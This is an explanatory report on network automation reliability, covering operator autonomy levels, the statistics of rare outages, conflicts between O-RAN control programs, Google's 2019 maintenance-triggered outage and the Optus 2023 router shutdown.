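The gap between the first two figures makes sense, since an agent can sort alarms but can't replace a circuit board. Level 4 at China Mobile is also a long way from Elisa's empty room, because a 30% cut leaves most of the back-office staff in place. An earlier case study reported smaller efficiency gains of 10% to 20% in operations and maintenance, and energy savings of 3% to 5% at participating sites.

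Average repair time is a useful measure for customers but a poor one for safety, because the average can hide a fault that the software made worse. If a hundred faults that each took 100 minutes to repair now take 70 minutes each, the average falls by 30%. If the software made one of those faults worse, so that it took 170 minutes, the average would still fall by 29%.

Most other operators are further behind, at Level 2 or 3, according to *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, which the mobile operators' alliance NGMN published in August 2026. At these levels people remain in the loop "at least for approvals". When a problem falls outside the existing rules, staff may have to reassess the situation, change the workflow or write new scripts.

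The operators' own answers to IBM in 2025 were slightly lower still, averaging Level 1.9 across the parts of their networks. Many of those parts stop at Level 3 because missing data or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return from Level 4. But 81% of the 80 operators in a TM Forum survey reported in June 2026 were aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030.

China Mobile's claim and NGMN's assessment are compatible, because operators usually reach Level 4 one process at a time. Telefónica's Brazilian company Vivo, for example, has an automated repair loop in its 5G core network. The loop detects an anomaly, finds the cause, applies a remedy and checks that service has recovered, trying a second remedy if it hasn't. Telefónica says that no person intervenes and that the loop cuts the average repair time for the incidents it covers by 30 minutes.

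Rakuten Mobile in Japan has automated repairs more gradually. When its management software recognises a known problem, it shows staff a possible automatic remedy, how often the problem has occurred and how those cases turned out. Staff can then tick a box to let the software apply the remedy by itself, and they decide how quickly to extend this automation. They can therefore judge each remedy by the record for that specific fault, which is a better basis for trust than a general rating.

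Vodafone's operations director, Didier Clavero, told the same conference as Hossain that the company aims for benefits rather than a Level 4 or 5 rating as such. Its German network stands at around Level 3.5. Vodafone reports that critical incidents across its European operations fell by more than 80% in three years. Elisa reported a similar fall, but over a much longer period. The two companies may well define an incident differently, and without their definitions and baselines, the percentages don't show whose automation is better.

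### Many small repairs and one large outage

*A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports how often Facebook's software repaired network faults without human help. The software fixed 99.7% of faults in rack switches, each of which connects one rack of servers, and 99.5% in the fabric switches that join the racks together. It fixed 75% in core devices, which carry traffic between data centres and to the outside world.

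This was conventional automation, and it worked extremely well on equipment that Facebook had in great numbers. It handled the smallest share of faults at the core, where a single device mattered most. People handled one in four faults there, compared with about one in 300 on the rack switches. Serious incidents continued, and maintenance was their most common known cause over seven years of incident reports, at 17%, ahead of hardware failure.

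Even a high repair rate doesn't account for the faults that automation itself causes. Suppose an operator has 1,000 incidents a year, each of which cuts off 500 customers for two hours, for a total of one million lost customer-hours. Automation reduces the number of incidents by 83%, as at Elisa, saving 830,000 customer-hours a year. Then a mistake by the automation cuts off five million customers for ten hours. This raises the year's incident count only from 170 to 171, but it loses 50 million customer-hours, or about 60 years of savings.

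Automation may also prevent large outages. Either way, the operator needs to know how often they occur with and without it, and a few years without one aren't enough to establish that. Elisa's slides report no critical major faults from 2016 to late 2021, a period of at most six years. If such faults occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−rt). The table applies this formula to six years without such a fault.

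| True average rate | Chance of six years without one |
|---|---|
| One every 2 years | 5% |
| One every 6 years | 37% |
| One every 20 years | 74% |
| One every 60 years | 90% |

Elisa's record therefore makes a rate of one every two years unlikely. But it gives little evidence of whether the rate is one every 20 years or one every 60, and in the invented example, automation does customers more good than harm at one of those rates but not the other.

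The opposite mistake is to blame automation or AI just because several large outages happen close together. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) considered whether the cause was a coordinated attack, the accelerating pace of software changes or something that people had overlooked for years.

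The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. AI was indirectly connected to one outage, the National Security Agency's, which the director of national intelligence attributed to patching software flaws that AI had found. Organisations have been hurrying to patch such flaws, so AI added to the pressure for changes, which is very different from an AI system making a wrong change to a network. Much of the talk about AI as the common cause went beyond this evidence.

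No one can calculate a failure rate from that week either. The list mixes very different kinds of organisation, and people drew it up because the outages had already happened close together. To judge whether the number was unusual, an investigator would need to know how many outages of similar size occur in an ordinary week. To judge the part played by automation, they would also need an established cause for each outage and a count of how many networks ran similar automation without trouble. Repair software at the same companies could have fixed thousands of small faults that week, which would have given it a very high success rate despite the outages.

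## Controllers that undo each other's settings in radio networks

Operators automate one process at a time, so a mobile network accumulates separate control programs that act on the same equipment. Even if each program works correctly, its corrections change the conditions that the others measure, and another may respond as if the traffic had changed. Engineers have studied this problem closely in radio networks, where a newer design lets many suppliers write the control programs.

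### The open radio access network and its two controllers

Traditionally, one manufacturer supplied a base station and the software that tuned it. The open radio access network (O-RAN) divides the base station into parts with published interfaces, so operators can combine products from competing suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators, manufacturers and researchers, writes the specifications.

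The slower of O-RAN's two controllers runs programs called rApps, which work on timescales longer than a second and set general policies. The faster one runs xApps, which respond within ten milliseconds to one second. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes four typical xApps:

- Handover optimisation adjusts when phones switch cells, so that fewer connections drop.
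- Load balancing moves phones from busy cells to quieter ones.
- Coverage and capacity optimisation tunes transmit power.
- Energy saving switches off lightly used cells.

*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, traces conflicts between such programs to the self-organising functions of 4G, which predate O-RAN. In those networks, a single manufacturer wrote all the functions and could work out in advance how they would interact. But an O-RAN operator may buy xApps from several suppliers without access to the xApps' internal logic. The survey cites an industry count of more than 50 independent suppliers, and controllers built to run potentially hundreds of xApps.

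### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter to different values. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, give the example of an xApp that assigns a phone to one cell just before another xApp assigns it to a different cell. Only the second command has a lasting effect, so the first xApp may misjudge what its command achieved.

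In an indirect conflict, the programs set different parameters that affect the same thing. Tilting an antenna moves the boundary at which phones switch cells. So does changing the cell's offset, a number the network adds to the cell's measured signal strength when comparing cells. If one program controls the tilt and another the offset, each may keep correcting the other's changes, making the boundary swing back and forth.

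In an implicit conflict, one program harms another's goal through a link that nobody has identified. For example, an energy-saving xApp may switch off one of the frequency bands (carriers) on which a cell transmits. This reduces the cell's capacity, and phone connections slow down. A second xApp that manages service quality detects the slowdown but has no data on its cause. Once engineers document the link, the conflict counts as indirect.

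### A worked example: phones that move back and forth

In this invented example, 50 phones are near the boundary between cell A, which is crowded, and cell B, which is quiet. A's signal reaches them 3 decibels (dB) stronger than B's. The network adds an offset to B's signal before comparing the two, and moves a phone to the other cell only if that cell's signal is then more than 2 dB stronger. At first the offset is zero, so the phones use A. A load-balancing program and a handover program can both change the offset.

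| Step | Program that acts | Offset for B | Cell the phones use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 dB | A | A is overloaded |
| 1 | Load balancing | 6 dB | B | A has room, but B's weaker signal causes dropped calls |
| 2 | Handover optimisation | 0 dB | A | Fewer calls drop, but A is overloaded again |
| 3 | Load balancing | 6 dB | B | The same as step 1 |

This continues for as long as A is crowded. If each program runs every 20 seconds, ten seconds after the other, the 50 phones make 18,000 handovers an hour. Each handover uses some radio capacity, and A has little left. Yet both programs are working as designed, and each improves its own measure every time it acts.

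The 2 dB margin is meant to prevent this kind of flapping, like the two thresholds in the sleeping-cell example. It works if the offset stays between 1 and 5 dB, because then neither cell is more than 2 dB ahead. But one program sets the offset above that range and the other sets it below.

A waiting period wouldn't solve the problem either. The load-balancing xApp in *Inter-DU Load Balancing in an Experimental Over-the-Air 5G Open Radio Access Network* (2025) moves a phone only after the load has stayed high for ten seconds. This prevents needless moves during brief peaks, but cell A is crowded whenever the phones return to it, so waiting would only slow the cycle down.

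This is a direct conflict because both programs set the offset. If the handover program changed the 2 dB margin instead, the conflict would be indirect, but the phones could still move back and forth.

### Measured losses

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which two xApps ran first separately and then together on a radio emulator with one base station and six user devices. One aimed to maximise broadband users' speed by giving them a lot of capacity, and the other aimed to save energy by giving them little. On its own, the first delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second (Mbps). When both ran, neither achieved its goal. Speed fell by about half, and the base station still used more capacity than it did with the energy-saving xApp alone.

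The size of the loss varied with the xApps and the traffic. In another comparison, two xApps with very different settings reduced throughput by 32%, and two with similar settings reduced it by 16%. A second group of users, who needed very little capacity, was hardly affected.

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, used real radio transmission and three phones. They divided a cell into two slices, one for priority users and one for ordinary users. Every ten seconds, two xApps each set the slices' shares of capacity. The first used a formula that averaged the priority slice's fraction of the phones with an equal split:

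priority share = (fraction of phones in the priority slice + 1/2) / 2

The second program always gave each slice half. With one phone in each slice, the formula also gave each slice half, so the programs agreed, and a test with only those two phones would have found no conflict. After a minute, a third phone joined the priority slice. The formula now gave that slice (2/3 + 1/2) / 2, or about 58%, and the two programs began overwriting each other's settings.

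The phones' speeds became unstable, with a standard deviation that averaged 2.96 Mbps over ten runs. In ten further runs, the controller always rejected the second program's conflicting commands, and the average standard deviation fell 78% to 0.65 Mbps. In one run without this rule, a phone's speed repeatedly swung by a factor of more than two, far more than an eight-point difference in shares would explain. The experiment is good evidence of instability but weak evidence of lost capacity. Average speed was 14.2 Mbps without the rule and 15.1 Mbps with it, but individual runs ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 Mbps, so that difference could be chance.

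*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) reports 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 possible implicit ones in 17 minutes on a test network with five phones. The researchers had built the conflict into the experiment. One program gave each of three slices about a third of the cell's capacity, while another guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each slice. Each guarantee exceeded its slice's share, and together they came to 120% of the cell, so every logged round produced three direct conflicts and one indirect one. The 11 possible implicit conflicts may have been ordinary changes in traffic. The researchers counted incompatible commands but did not measure their effect on users.

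How often each program acts also affects how long it controls a setting. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, point out that in a direct conflict the latest command determines the setting. A program that acts every *τ* seconds therefore controls the setting for a share of the time equal to 1/*τ* divided by the sum of 1/*τ* for all the competing programs. If an energy-saving program acts every two seconds and a throughput program every ten, the energy-saving program controls the setting about 83% of the time. A supplier could make its program dominate by having it send commands more often. For the same reason, a fast xApp can override a policy from an rApp before the rApp can respond.

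The conflicting programs in these four experiments used fixed rules, formulas or random settings around a fixed average, so machine learning wasn't the cause. *PACIFISTA* also compared xApps trained by reinforcement learning and found little conflict, but those xApps had the same goals. None of the experiments used more than six phones, and none shows how much such conflicts harm a commercial network.

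### Priority rules and coordinators

The simplest remedy is to rank the programs and reject the lower-ranked program's command when two conflict. This stabilised the phones in Sultana and colleagues' experiment, but it means the lower-ranked program only partly achieves its goal. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated load balancing and handover optimisation in a network with 19 base stations and 380 moving users, and compared each ranking with having no rule.

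| Program with priority | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Handover optimisation | Handovers fell by more than 7% | The network blocked more calls |
| Load balancing | Blocked calls fell by more than 7%, and user satisfaction rose by 0.7% | Handovers and dropped connections increased |

A priority rule can stop the programs from fighting, but the operator still has to decide which problem its customers will have.

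Applying such a rule requires a coordinator, software that checks each command before it reaches a base station. It finds direct conflicts by comparing the command with others still in force. To find indirect conflicts, it also needs a list of parameters that affect the same thing, such as antenna tilt and cell offset. It misses indirect conflicts between parameters that the list doesn't link. Checking also adds a delay, which matters when a control loop may have only ten milliseconds.

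A coordinator in one controller can also miss conflicts with programs in another. Wadud and colleagues found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between controllers in different places. A single program that ran the whole network would avoid this problem, but Brach del Prever and colleagues consider that impractical because the program would have to search too many combinations of settings and network conditions in real time.

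### Testing programs before they run

An operator could instead test every pair of programs in advance. As with combinations of faults, the number of tests grows much faster than the number of programs, because *n* programs form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and far more sets of three.

| Programs | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

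Testing every pair among 200 programs once, at ten minutes per pair, would take 138 days. Testing each pair at three combinations of speeds would take more than a year, even at a single level of traffic. Each time a supplier updated one program, the operator would have to retest it with the other 199. The operator would still miss any conflict that arises only when three programs run together.

*PACIFISTA* reduces the work by testing each program separately and recording how often it chooses each setting. Software then compares these profiles and gives each pair of programs a conflict score from 0 to 1. The operator sets the highest score it will accept. In one example, a limit of 0.25 allowed an xApp to run alongside only one of four others, while a limit of 0.5 allowed three. A strict limit prevents conflicts partly by keeping useful programs switched off.

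The 2026 follow-up combines the profiles, weighted by how often each program acts, to predict the effect of running two programs together. Its predictions for speed were fairly accurate. The predicted share of measurements at or below any given speed was within 17 percentage points of the actual share. For the capacity setting, the largest error was 45 points, because the energy-saving program behaved differently when responding to the other program. The method assumes that programs act much the same together as alone, and the researchers warn that it may be less accurate when programs react strongly to each other.

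It also predicts what share of the time a setting will spend at each value, but not how often the setting will change. In the worked example, the offset is zero half the time and 6 dB the other half. The same would be true if it changed only once a day, which would do little harm.

AI agents are beginning to do some of this screening. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) tested agents that decide which control requests to admit to a small live radio network. In one case, the agents rejected a request after three attempts and left the existing setting in place. In another, the network could deliver either of two promised speeds, but not both at once. The test covered only five cases on the live network, too few to show how often the agents would miss a conflict.

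### Undoing changes after harm appears

Engineers can't screen for a link they don't know exists, so they usually discover implicit conflicts only after service gets worse. The coordinator proposed by Adamczyk and Kliks would monitor the network's performance and, whenever it fell, look for recent commands that might be responsible. It would keep a count for each of these commands and report a conflict when the count passed a threshold. Customers could therefore have worse service several times before the coordinator acted. With hundreds of programs running, many harmless commands would also come just before a fall in performance by chance.

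Even when the coordinator has identified which command to undo, reversing it may be difficult. Belter and Głąbowski note that rollback requires a record of the previous state and a procedure for restoring it. Reactivating a carrier is fairly easy, but moving a running service back to its old location may not be, and the operator may need to compensate for the change instead.

Some conflicts also resolve themselves, so intervening immediately can waste effort. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulated a coverage program and an energy-saving program that made opposing requests for transmit power. The triage software left the conflict alone, postponed a decision or intervened, depending on how long the problem had lasted and how confident the forecast was. This reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. The benefit depends on the forecast, because a wrong one would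 leave customers with poor service for longer.

### Optimising together

Joint optimisation looks for a setting that serves several goals at once. In the worked example, a fixed offset of 3 dB would move only phones that receive B almost as well as A. This would relieve A a little and cause few dropped calls, while the 50 phones would stay where they were.

Sometimes the programs need no joint controller. Wadud and colleagues describe simulations of programs that act only when a measurement leaves an acceptable range. Two such programs can share a parameter if some value of it keeps both measurements in range, because neither program will change it once it reaches that value.

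Developers can also train programs together. In one study covered by the survey, programs for allocating power and capacity performed better when trained together than when trained separately. In another, researchers merged separately trained programs into a single model, but that model needs retraining whenever the operator adds a program. Joint training also becomes harder as the number of programs grows, and it requires competing suppliers to cooperate, which undermines one of O-RAN's main attractions, the freedom to buy programs independently.

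### Approvals that go out of date

A check before execution approves a command for the network as it is at that moment. Belter and Głąbowski argue that the approval should lapse if the assumptions behind it stop being true.

In one example, traffic is low and an energy-saving program proposes to switch off a carrier. A check confirms that demand is below the limit, the remaining capacity is sufficient and no other program needs the carrier. Before the command runs, another program forecasts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The approval was correct when it was given, but switching off the carrier now would remove capacity just before customers need it.

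Belter and Głąbowski represent a decision *d* as an action with its assumptions and its dependencies, meaning the resources and other programs it relies on. The decision is valid at time *t* only if the network then satisfies the assumptions and the dependencies have not changed beyond acceptable limits. It can therefore be valid when it is checked at *t*₀ but invalid when the command runs at *t*₁. A second check at *t*₁ might lead to a reduction in power instead of the shutdown, which would save some energy and keep the carrier available.

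The second check requires knowing what was assumed in the first, and a trained model doesn't come with a list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest recording the conditions under which the model made its decision and checking again if they change. Their proposal, part of a design for runtime assurance, has not yet been tested. How well it works would depend heavily on the size of the change that triggers a new check. Traffic changes constantly, so a very sensitive trigger would invalidate almost every approval, while a less sensitive one could miss an important change.

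The time available to check an action is also short. If a control loop must finish within 100 milliseconds, and it needs 60 to choose an action and 25 to carry it out, only 15 remain for checking. The network can still change during the 25 milliseconds after the check. Human approval gives the network much more time to change. If an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing a command, it will be carried out using information that is ten minutes old, unless the software checks the assumptions again first.

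## Google, June 2019: maintenance software switched off the network's controllers

On Sunday 2 June 2019, a data-centre maintenance program at Google stopped the software controlling Google's network in several places at once. For about four hours, customers could not reach some of Google's cloud regions in North and South America, although most of the equipment that carries traffic was still working. The program was conventional automation starting a planned maintenance job. The failure came from a bug in its code and two wrong settings elsewhere, not from a conflict between programs like the radio programs that overwrite one another's settings.

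### How Google automates maintenance

Google runs its programs as "jobs" on large groups of computers called clusters. Cluster management software decides which computer runs each job, and can start, move or stop it. Google divides the machines at each site among several cluster managers, so that the failure of one manager does not stop everything there.

The network's controllers are also jobs, and they run on dedicated computers but under the same kind of cluster management software as Google's other jobs. The controllers work out routes and send instructions to the switches, which forward the traffic. They belong to Orion, which Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues (2021) describe as Google's second-generation control plane.

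Work on the power supply or the network can interrupt the computers at a site. Any one site rarely needs such work, but with so many sites Google is always doing it somewhere, so software handles much of it. Google Cloud (2019) explains in its incident report that each job carries a label specifying what should happen to it during maintenance. Usually the cluster manager either moves the job to a computer outside the affected area or stops it and restarts it afterwards. Stopping is fine for a job that analyses last month's sales, but risky for a network controller unless another controller can take over.

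### Two wrong settings and one bug

Google traced the outage to three faults. The last column of the table is an inference from Google's description of how the system worked.

| Fault | Effect | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The controllers' labels specified stopping during maintenance | The controllers would shut down | The controllers would have moved elsewhere and kept running |
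| The controllers' cluster managers were marked as eligible for a rare type of maintenance | This maintenance could reach the controllers | The maintenance would have left the controllers alone |
| A bug let the maintenance software stop several independent clusters at once, even at different sites | One event could affect many sites | The software would have stopped one cluster, and the others would have kept the network running |

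The outage required all three faults. Google called the two settings "normally-benign". A setting that stops a job during maintenance has no effect until maintenance reaches that job, and this type of maintenance was rare, so engineers could have run the network for years without noticing anything wrong.

To limit how far a failure could spread, Google had placed controllers physically close to the switches they managed, according to slides by Ferguson and colleagues. But controllers for different places shared a job-management group, so shutting down one group could stop controllers in several places. In *CAPA*, a later paper on how Google protects its data-centre networks, Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024) explain that Google had separated the controllers, their computers and the switches but had overlooked the job scheduler.

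Google's first public account, *An update on Sunday’s service disruption* (Sloss, 2019), came out the day after the outage. It attributed the outage to a configuration change that was meant for a few servers in one region but reached many more in neighbouring regions. The incident report three days later identified the maintenance event and the three faults that caused the outage.

### From 11:45 to 16:10

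All times are US Pacific time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance began at one site, and the software stopped controllers at several |
| 11:47 | Google's engineers received an alert |
| 11:47 to 11:49 | Users began to lose service |
| 13:01 | Engineers had found the cause and halted the maintenance software |
| 14:03 | They began to distribute a new configuration to the controllers |
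| 15:19 | Network capacity began to return |
| 16:10 | Google restored full service |

Some of these times are uncertain. The incident report's header puts the end at 15:40, and a few of its packet-loss figures begin at 11:38, seven minutes before the stated start. The monitoring company ThousandEyes found that one affected service was fully available again only by 16:45, according to measurements published by Data Center Dynamics.

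According to the table, engineers took 76 minutes to find and halt the maintenance software. Halting it did not bring back the controllers it had stopped, and the network took another 189 minutes to recover, 71% of the whole outage.

### Why fail static lasted only a few minutes

Google had planned for the loss of its controllers by designing its network to fail static, which means that it keeps forwarding traffic on its last known settings. This is possible because switches store their instructions and don't need to contact a controller about every packet.

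Google uses the same principle when controllers are running but lose contact with switches. Ferguson and colleagues contrast it with failing closed, in which the controller sends traffic around any switch it cannot reach. Suppose 20 switches share a load equally. If one stops responding, avoiding it removes only 5% of capacity, so the controller fails closed. If 12 stop responding, avoiding them would force all the traffic through the other eight. The controller is more likely to have lost its connection to 12 working switches than all 12 are to have failed, so it leaves the traffic where it is.

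In Google's experience, failing static is almost always the right response in such cases, because controllers lose contact with working switches more often than the switches fail. But without controllers, a network cannot work out the best new routes when links break or demand shifts, so its old settings become less suitable over time.

On 2 June the network ran normally for several minutes, according to Google Cloud. This was probably two to four minutes, since users began to lose service between 11:47 and 11:49. The protection then failed at the connections between sites, where Google used BGP to exchange routes.

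BGP neighbours also send each other regular "keep-alive" messages. After three missed messages, a neighbour treats the sender as failed and withdraws the routes through it, as Liu and colleagues explain. With messages a minute apart, for example, this would take about three minutes. The rule makes sense for a traditional router, which both sends the messages and carries the traffic, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it has failed.

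In Google's design, the controllers sent the BGP messages from their own servers, while the switches carried the traffic. When the maintenance software stopped the controllers, the messages stopped too, and BGP withdrew routes over links that still worked. Fail static had protected the instructions inside the switches, but it could not make neighbouring networks keep sending traffic to those switches.

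### A traffic jam on a working network

The affected regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity, according to Sloss. Traffic crowded onto the remaining links, and Google's systems automatically dropped large transfers that could tolerate delay to make room for small, urgent ones. That automation worked well. Google Search slowed only slightly and briefly, but services that move a lot of data were affected more. YouTube views fell by 2.5% for an hour, and traffic to Google's cloud storage fell by 30%. About 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had trouble with their accounts.

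The outage was worse in some places than these worldwide figures show. Customers' virtual machines in Northern Virginia, Los Angeles, Montreal and São Paulo were unreachable throughout the outage. In Los Angeles, 96% of requests to cloud storage failed. ThousandEyes, measuring from outside Google, lost every packet it sent to one service there for three and a half hours. Another service, in Google's Oregon region, stayed fully available.

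The effects reached some people's homes too. Owners of Google's Nest thermostats could not control them, Data Center Dynamics reported.

### Repair tools that needed the broken network

Google's engineers knew about the failure within two minutes. They aimed to diagnose and correct such problems within a few minutes, but this one took hours longer, partly because their tools had to compete with customers' traffic on the congested network. The congestion also disrupted monitoring, so they struggled to tell which services had failed and to give customers accurate information.

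Google had backup plans for losing these tools, but carrying them out took time. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities designed to withstand catastrophic failures, and others lowered the priority of less important traffic to relieve the congestion.

Engineers needed the network to use the tools that would repair it, which is a circular dependency. Google had partly guarded against this by connecting most of its switches to their controllers through a separate control network, but that helped little once the controllers themselves had stopped.

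Liu and colleagues describe a similar risk in Google's everyday management tools. These may depend on services such as distributed storage, which may depend on the networks of several clusters. A large enough outage could therefore lock engineers out. Google has separate "breakglass" tools with fewer dependencies for such cases. Engineers rarely need them, so a bug could go unnoticed until an emergency. Google therefore tests them regularly on a small scale and builds them as far as possible from the same code as its everyday tools. That is a reasonable compromise, but a bug in the shared code could disable both sets of tools.

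The controllers' configuration data was lost when every copy of the control software at several sites stopped, so engineers had to rebuild and redistribute the data as well as restart the controllers. This work accounts for much of the time between 13:01 and 15:19.

Orion's design probably contributed to the loss. Ferguson and colleagues explain that each controller program runs as three copies on different machines and that the programs share an in-memory database. The designers didn't require this database to survive a complete shutdown, since the software could reconstruct it from the switches and other sources. The three copies protect well against a broken machine but not against a command that stops all three. Reconstruction is also much slower when many sites have to do it over a congested network.

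Some problems outlasted the main outage. The software managing customers' private network connections had entered a fail-safe state, which protects existing connections by blocking changes that might be wrong. Engineers had to take it out of that state manually in Los Angeles, Montreal and São Paulo, where the private connections returned only at 16:30. Another Google service, which helps customers run interfaces to their own programs, failed to process half of its configuration updates until Tuesday morning.

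### What Google changed

Google Cloud announced these changes four days after the outage:

- It halted the maintenance software until it had safeguards against stopping jobs at several sites at once.
- Its cluster managers would reject any such request, whichever program sent it.
- The network's controllers would reject the type of maintenance request that had stopped them.
- Controllers at each site would store their configuration permanently, which Google expected to make recovery about ten times faster.
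- The network would fail static for longer, giving engineers time to restore the controllers before users noticed.
- Google would review and test its emergency tools, including those for informing customers, and add failures of this kind to its regular disaster exercises.

BGP made the fifth change difficult. In April 2021, Ferguson and colleagues still described fail-static behaviour for BGP connections as under development. By 2024 Google had a working version. Switches at the edge of a data centre now hold a second, static set of routes, which engineers rarely change. Traffic uses these routes if the BGP routes disappear. The static routes may be less efficient. Liu and colleagues have not proved that mixing static and BGP routes can never send packets round in a loop, but they have not seen it happen.

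The static routes have since prevented at least one failure. A bug in Google's load-balancing software caused a BGP route to be withdrawn, but traffic kept flowing on the static route. Liu and colleagues judge that static routes would also have reduced the damage in 2019, because the long-distance links were working. Better separation between job schedulers could have confined the failure to a single cluster.

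Liu and colleagues counted incidents from 2018 to 2022 in which a management operation caused one of Google's data-centre networks to lose at least 5% of test packets for five minutes or more. The 2019 outage accounted for 73% of these incidents' total duration.

### A check that does not trust the request

The bug made the maintenance request far too broad, but the software that received the request worked as designed. The cluster managers were eligible for the maintenance, and the controllers were labelled to be stopped during it, so the cluster managers stopped them. There was no independent check on whether it made sense to stop network controllers at several sites at once.

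*The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong inputs are a common cause of major outages in software-controlled networks that link distant sites. The paper is about inputs that misrepresent the state of the network, whereas Google's software received a bad maintenance request and bad labels. Either kind of input can cause an outage even when the software follows its instructions correctly.

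Google's most important change is therefore its decision to make cluster managers reject such requests from any source. A check inside the maintenance software might have shared that software's bug. The cluster managers only have to detect that a request would stop controllers at more than one site, not identify the error behind it. This in effect limits how much automation may remove at once.

Such a check could still miss harm that accumulates in steps. In another Google incident that Ferguson and colleagues describe, a faulty update disabled one of four controllers that each managed a quarter of a data-centre network's capacity. Important traffic needed less than a quarter of that capacity, so it still got through, and the update continued to the next controller. The software raised an alarm only after the update had reached all four. Google then changed the procedure so that each step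 had to succeed before the next could begin.

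## Optus 2023 and AT&T 2024: protective automation cut off whole networks

After its 2019 outage, Google added checks to block dangerous requests, but protective mechanisms can also cause outages. On 8 November 2023, about 90 routers at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, disconnected themselves to avoid an overload, and some 10 million people lost phone and internet service for most of the day. On 22 February 2024, a protective shutdown at AT&T Mobility, a US mobile operator, cut off every phone on its network. Both shutdowns were conventional automation, since the Optus routers applied a fixed limit and AT&T had configured its network to shut down in this way.

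### Routing tables and the preset limit

A router keeps a routing table, which lists blocks of addresses, called prefixes, and the neighbour that should receive traffic for each one. The router builds much of the table from its neighbours' BGP announcements, so the table's length depends partly on what other companies' equipment sends. If a neighbour suddenly announces far more prefixes than usual, the router may run out of memory.

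Manufacturers therefore let engineers limit how many prefixes a router accepts from each neighbour. According to Cisco, its routers by default issue a warning at 75% of the limit. If the number then exceeds the limit, the router ends its BGP session with that neighbour, and the two stop exchanging routes. Nokia's *BGP Prefix Limit per Address Family* describes how a Nokia router then deletes every route it learned from that neighbour, including the good ones, and recalculates its table. A network that fails static would instead keep using its last known routes.

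Both manufacturers offer alternatives.

| When there are too many prefixes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End the session until an engineer restores it | Protects the router | The connection stays down until someone acts |
| End the session and retry after a set time | Needs no engineer | The session drops again if the excess continues |
| Only log a warning | Traffic keeps flowing | The router may run out of memory |

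Some routers have a prefix limit even if no engineer has set one. In *BGP maximum-prefix on ASR9000s* (2020), a mailing-list discussion about one Cisco model, Hank Nussbacher reported a warning that a neighbour had sent 786,433 prefixes, one more than 75% of the default limit of 1,048,576. Another engineer replied that his team had been overriding the default since about 2010 by setting the limit to 4,294,967,295 wherever they didn't want one. So some engineers knew about such defaults years before the Optus outage, but the discussion doesn't show which settings Optus used.

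### From an upgrade overseas to 90 isolated routers

Optus exchanges traffic with foreign networks through STiX, an internet exchange run by its parent company, Singtel. On 8 November, Singtel was upgrading software at a STiX site in North America. The router that normally sent routes to Optus was out of service, so the routes came through another Singtel router. Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told a Senate inquiry that this link "happened to be configured differently" (Parliament of Australia, *The Optus network outage*). Many more routes than usual then spread through Optus's network. It is still unclear why changing routers had this effect.

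The extra routes reached about 90 provider edge routers, which connect customers' services to the core, the central network linking the country. The routers disconnected themselves from the core at 4:05 am Sydney time, when the number of routes exceeded their preset limits. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reports that these limits were Cisco's defaults. Optus described the setting only in general terms, but its logs showed alerts about too many prefixes, which suggests a limit like those described above.

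Optus had several layers of backup: exchanges across the country, spare routers within them and at least three fibre routes between major cities. But all of these depended on the edge routers. A spare router is little help if it receives the same routes as the main one, has the same limit and disconnects at the same moment.

Optus at first blamed routing changes from an international network. Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause, and Cisco said its routers had "performed as configured". These statements are compatible because the upgrade triggered the outage, but Optus's network should have been able to cope with it, as Bayer Rosmarin acknowledged. She also said that a failsafe "that our team was not aware of" had shut down the routers. This lack of awareness was perhaps the most serious weakness, because engineers can't plan for an automatic response they don't know exists.

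### Six hours of diagnosis and visits to 14 sites

Optus's engineers investigated six possible causes. They first suspected their own work from that night and reversed it, but this didn't help. They also considered a cyberattack, a fault in the system that authenticates customers, and problems at suppliers. At 10:21 am they found that resetting the routing connections restored service. Home internet began to return at 10:38, and by 4 pm Optus had restored service to 99% of customers. Diagnosis took 6 hours and 16 minutes, slightly more than half of the outage.

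Engineers normally restart a router by sending it a command over the network, but these routers had disconnected themselves from that network. Staff therefore had to go to 14 sites and restart about 100 devices by hand, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. Google's engineers faced a similar problem in 2019, when their repair tools depended on the network they were trying to repair.

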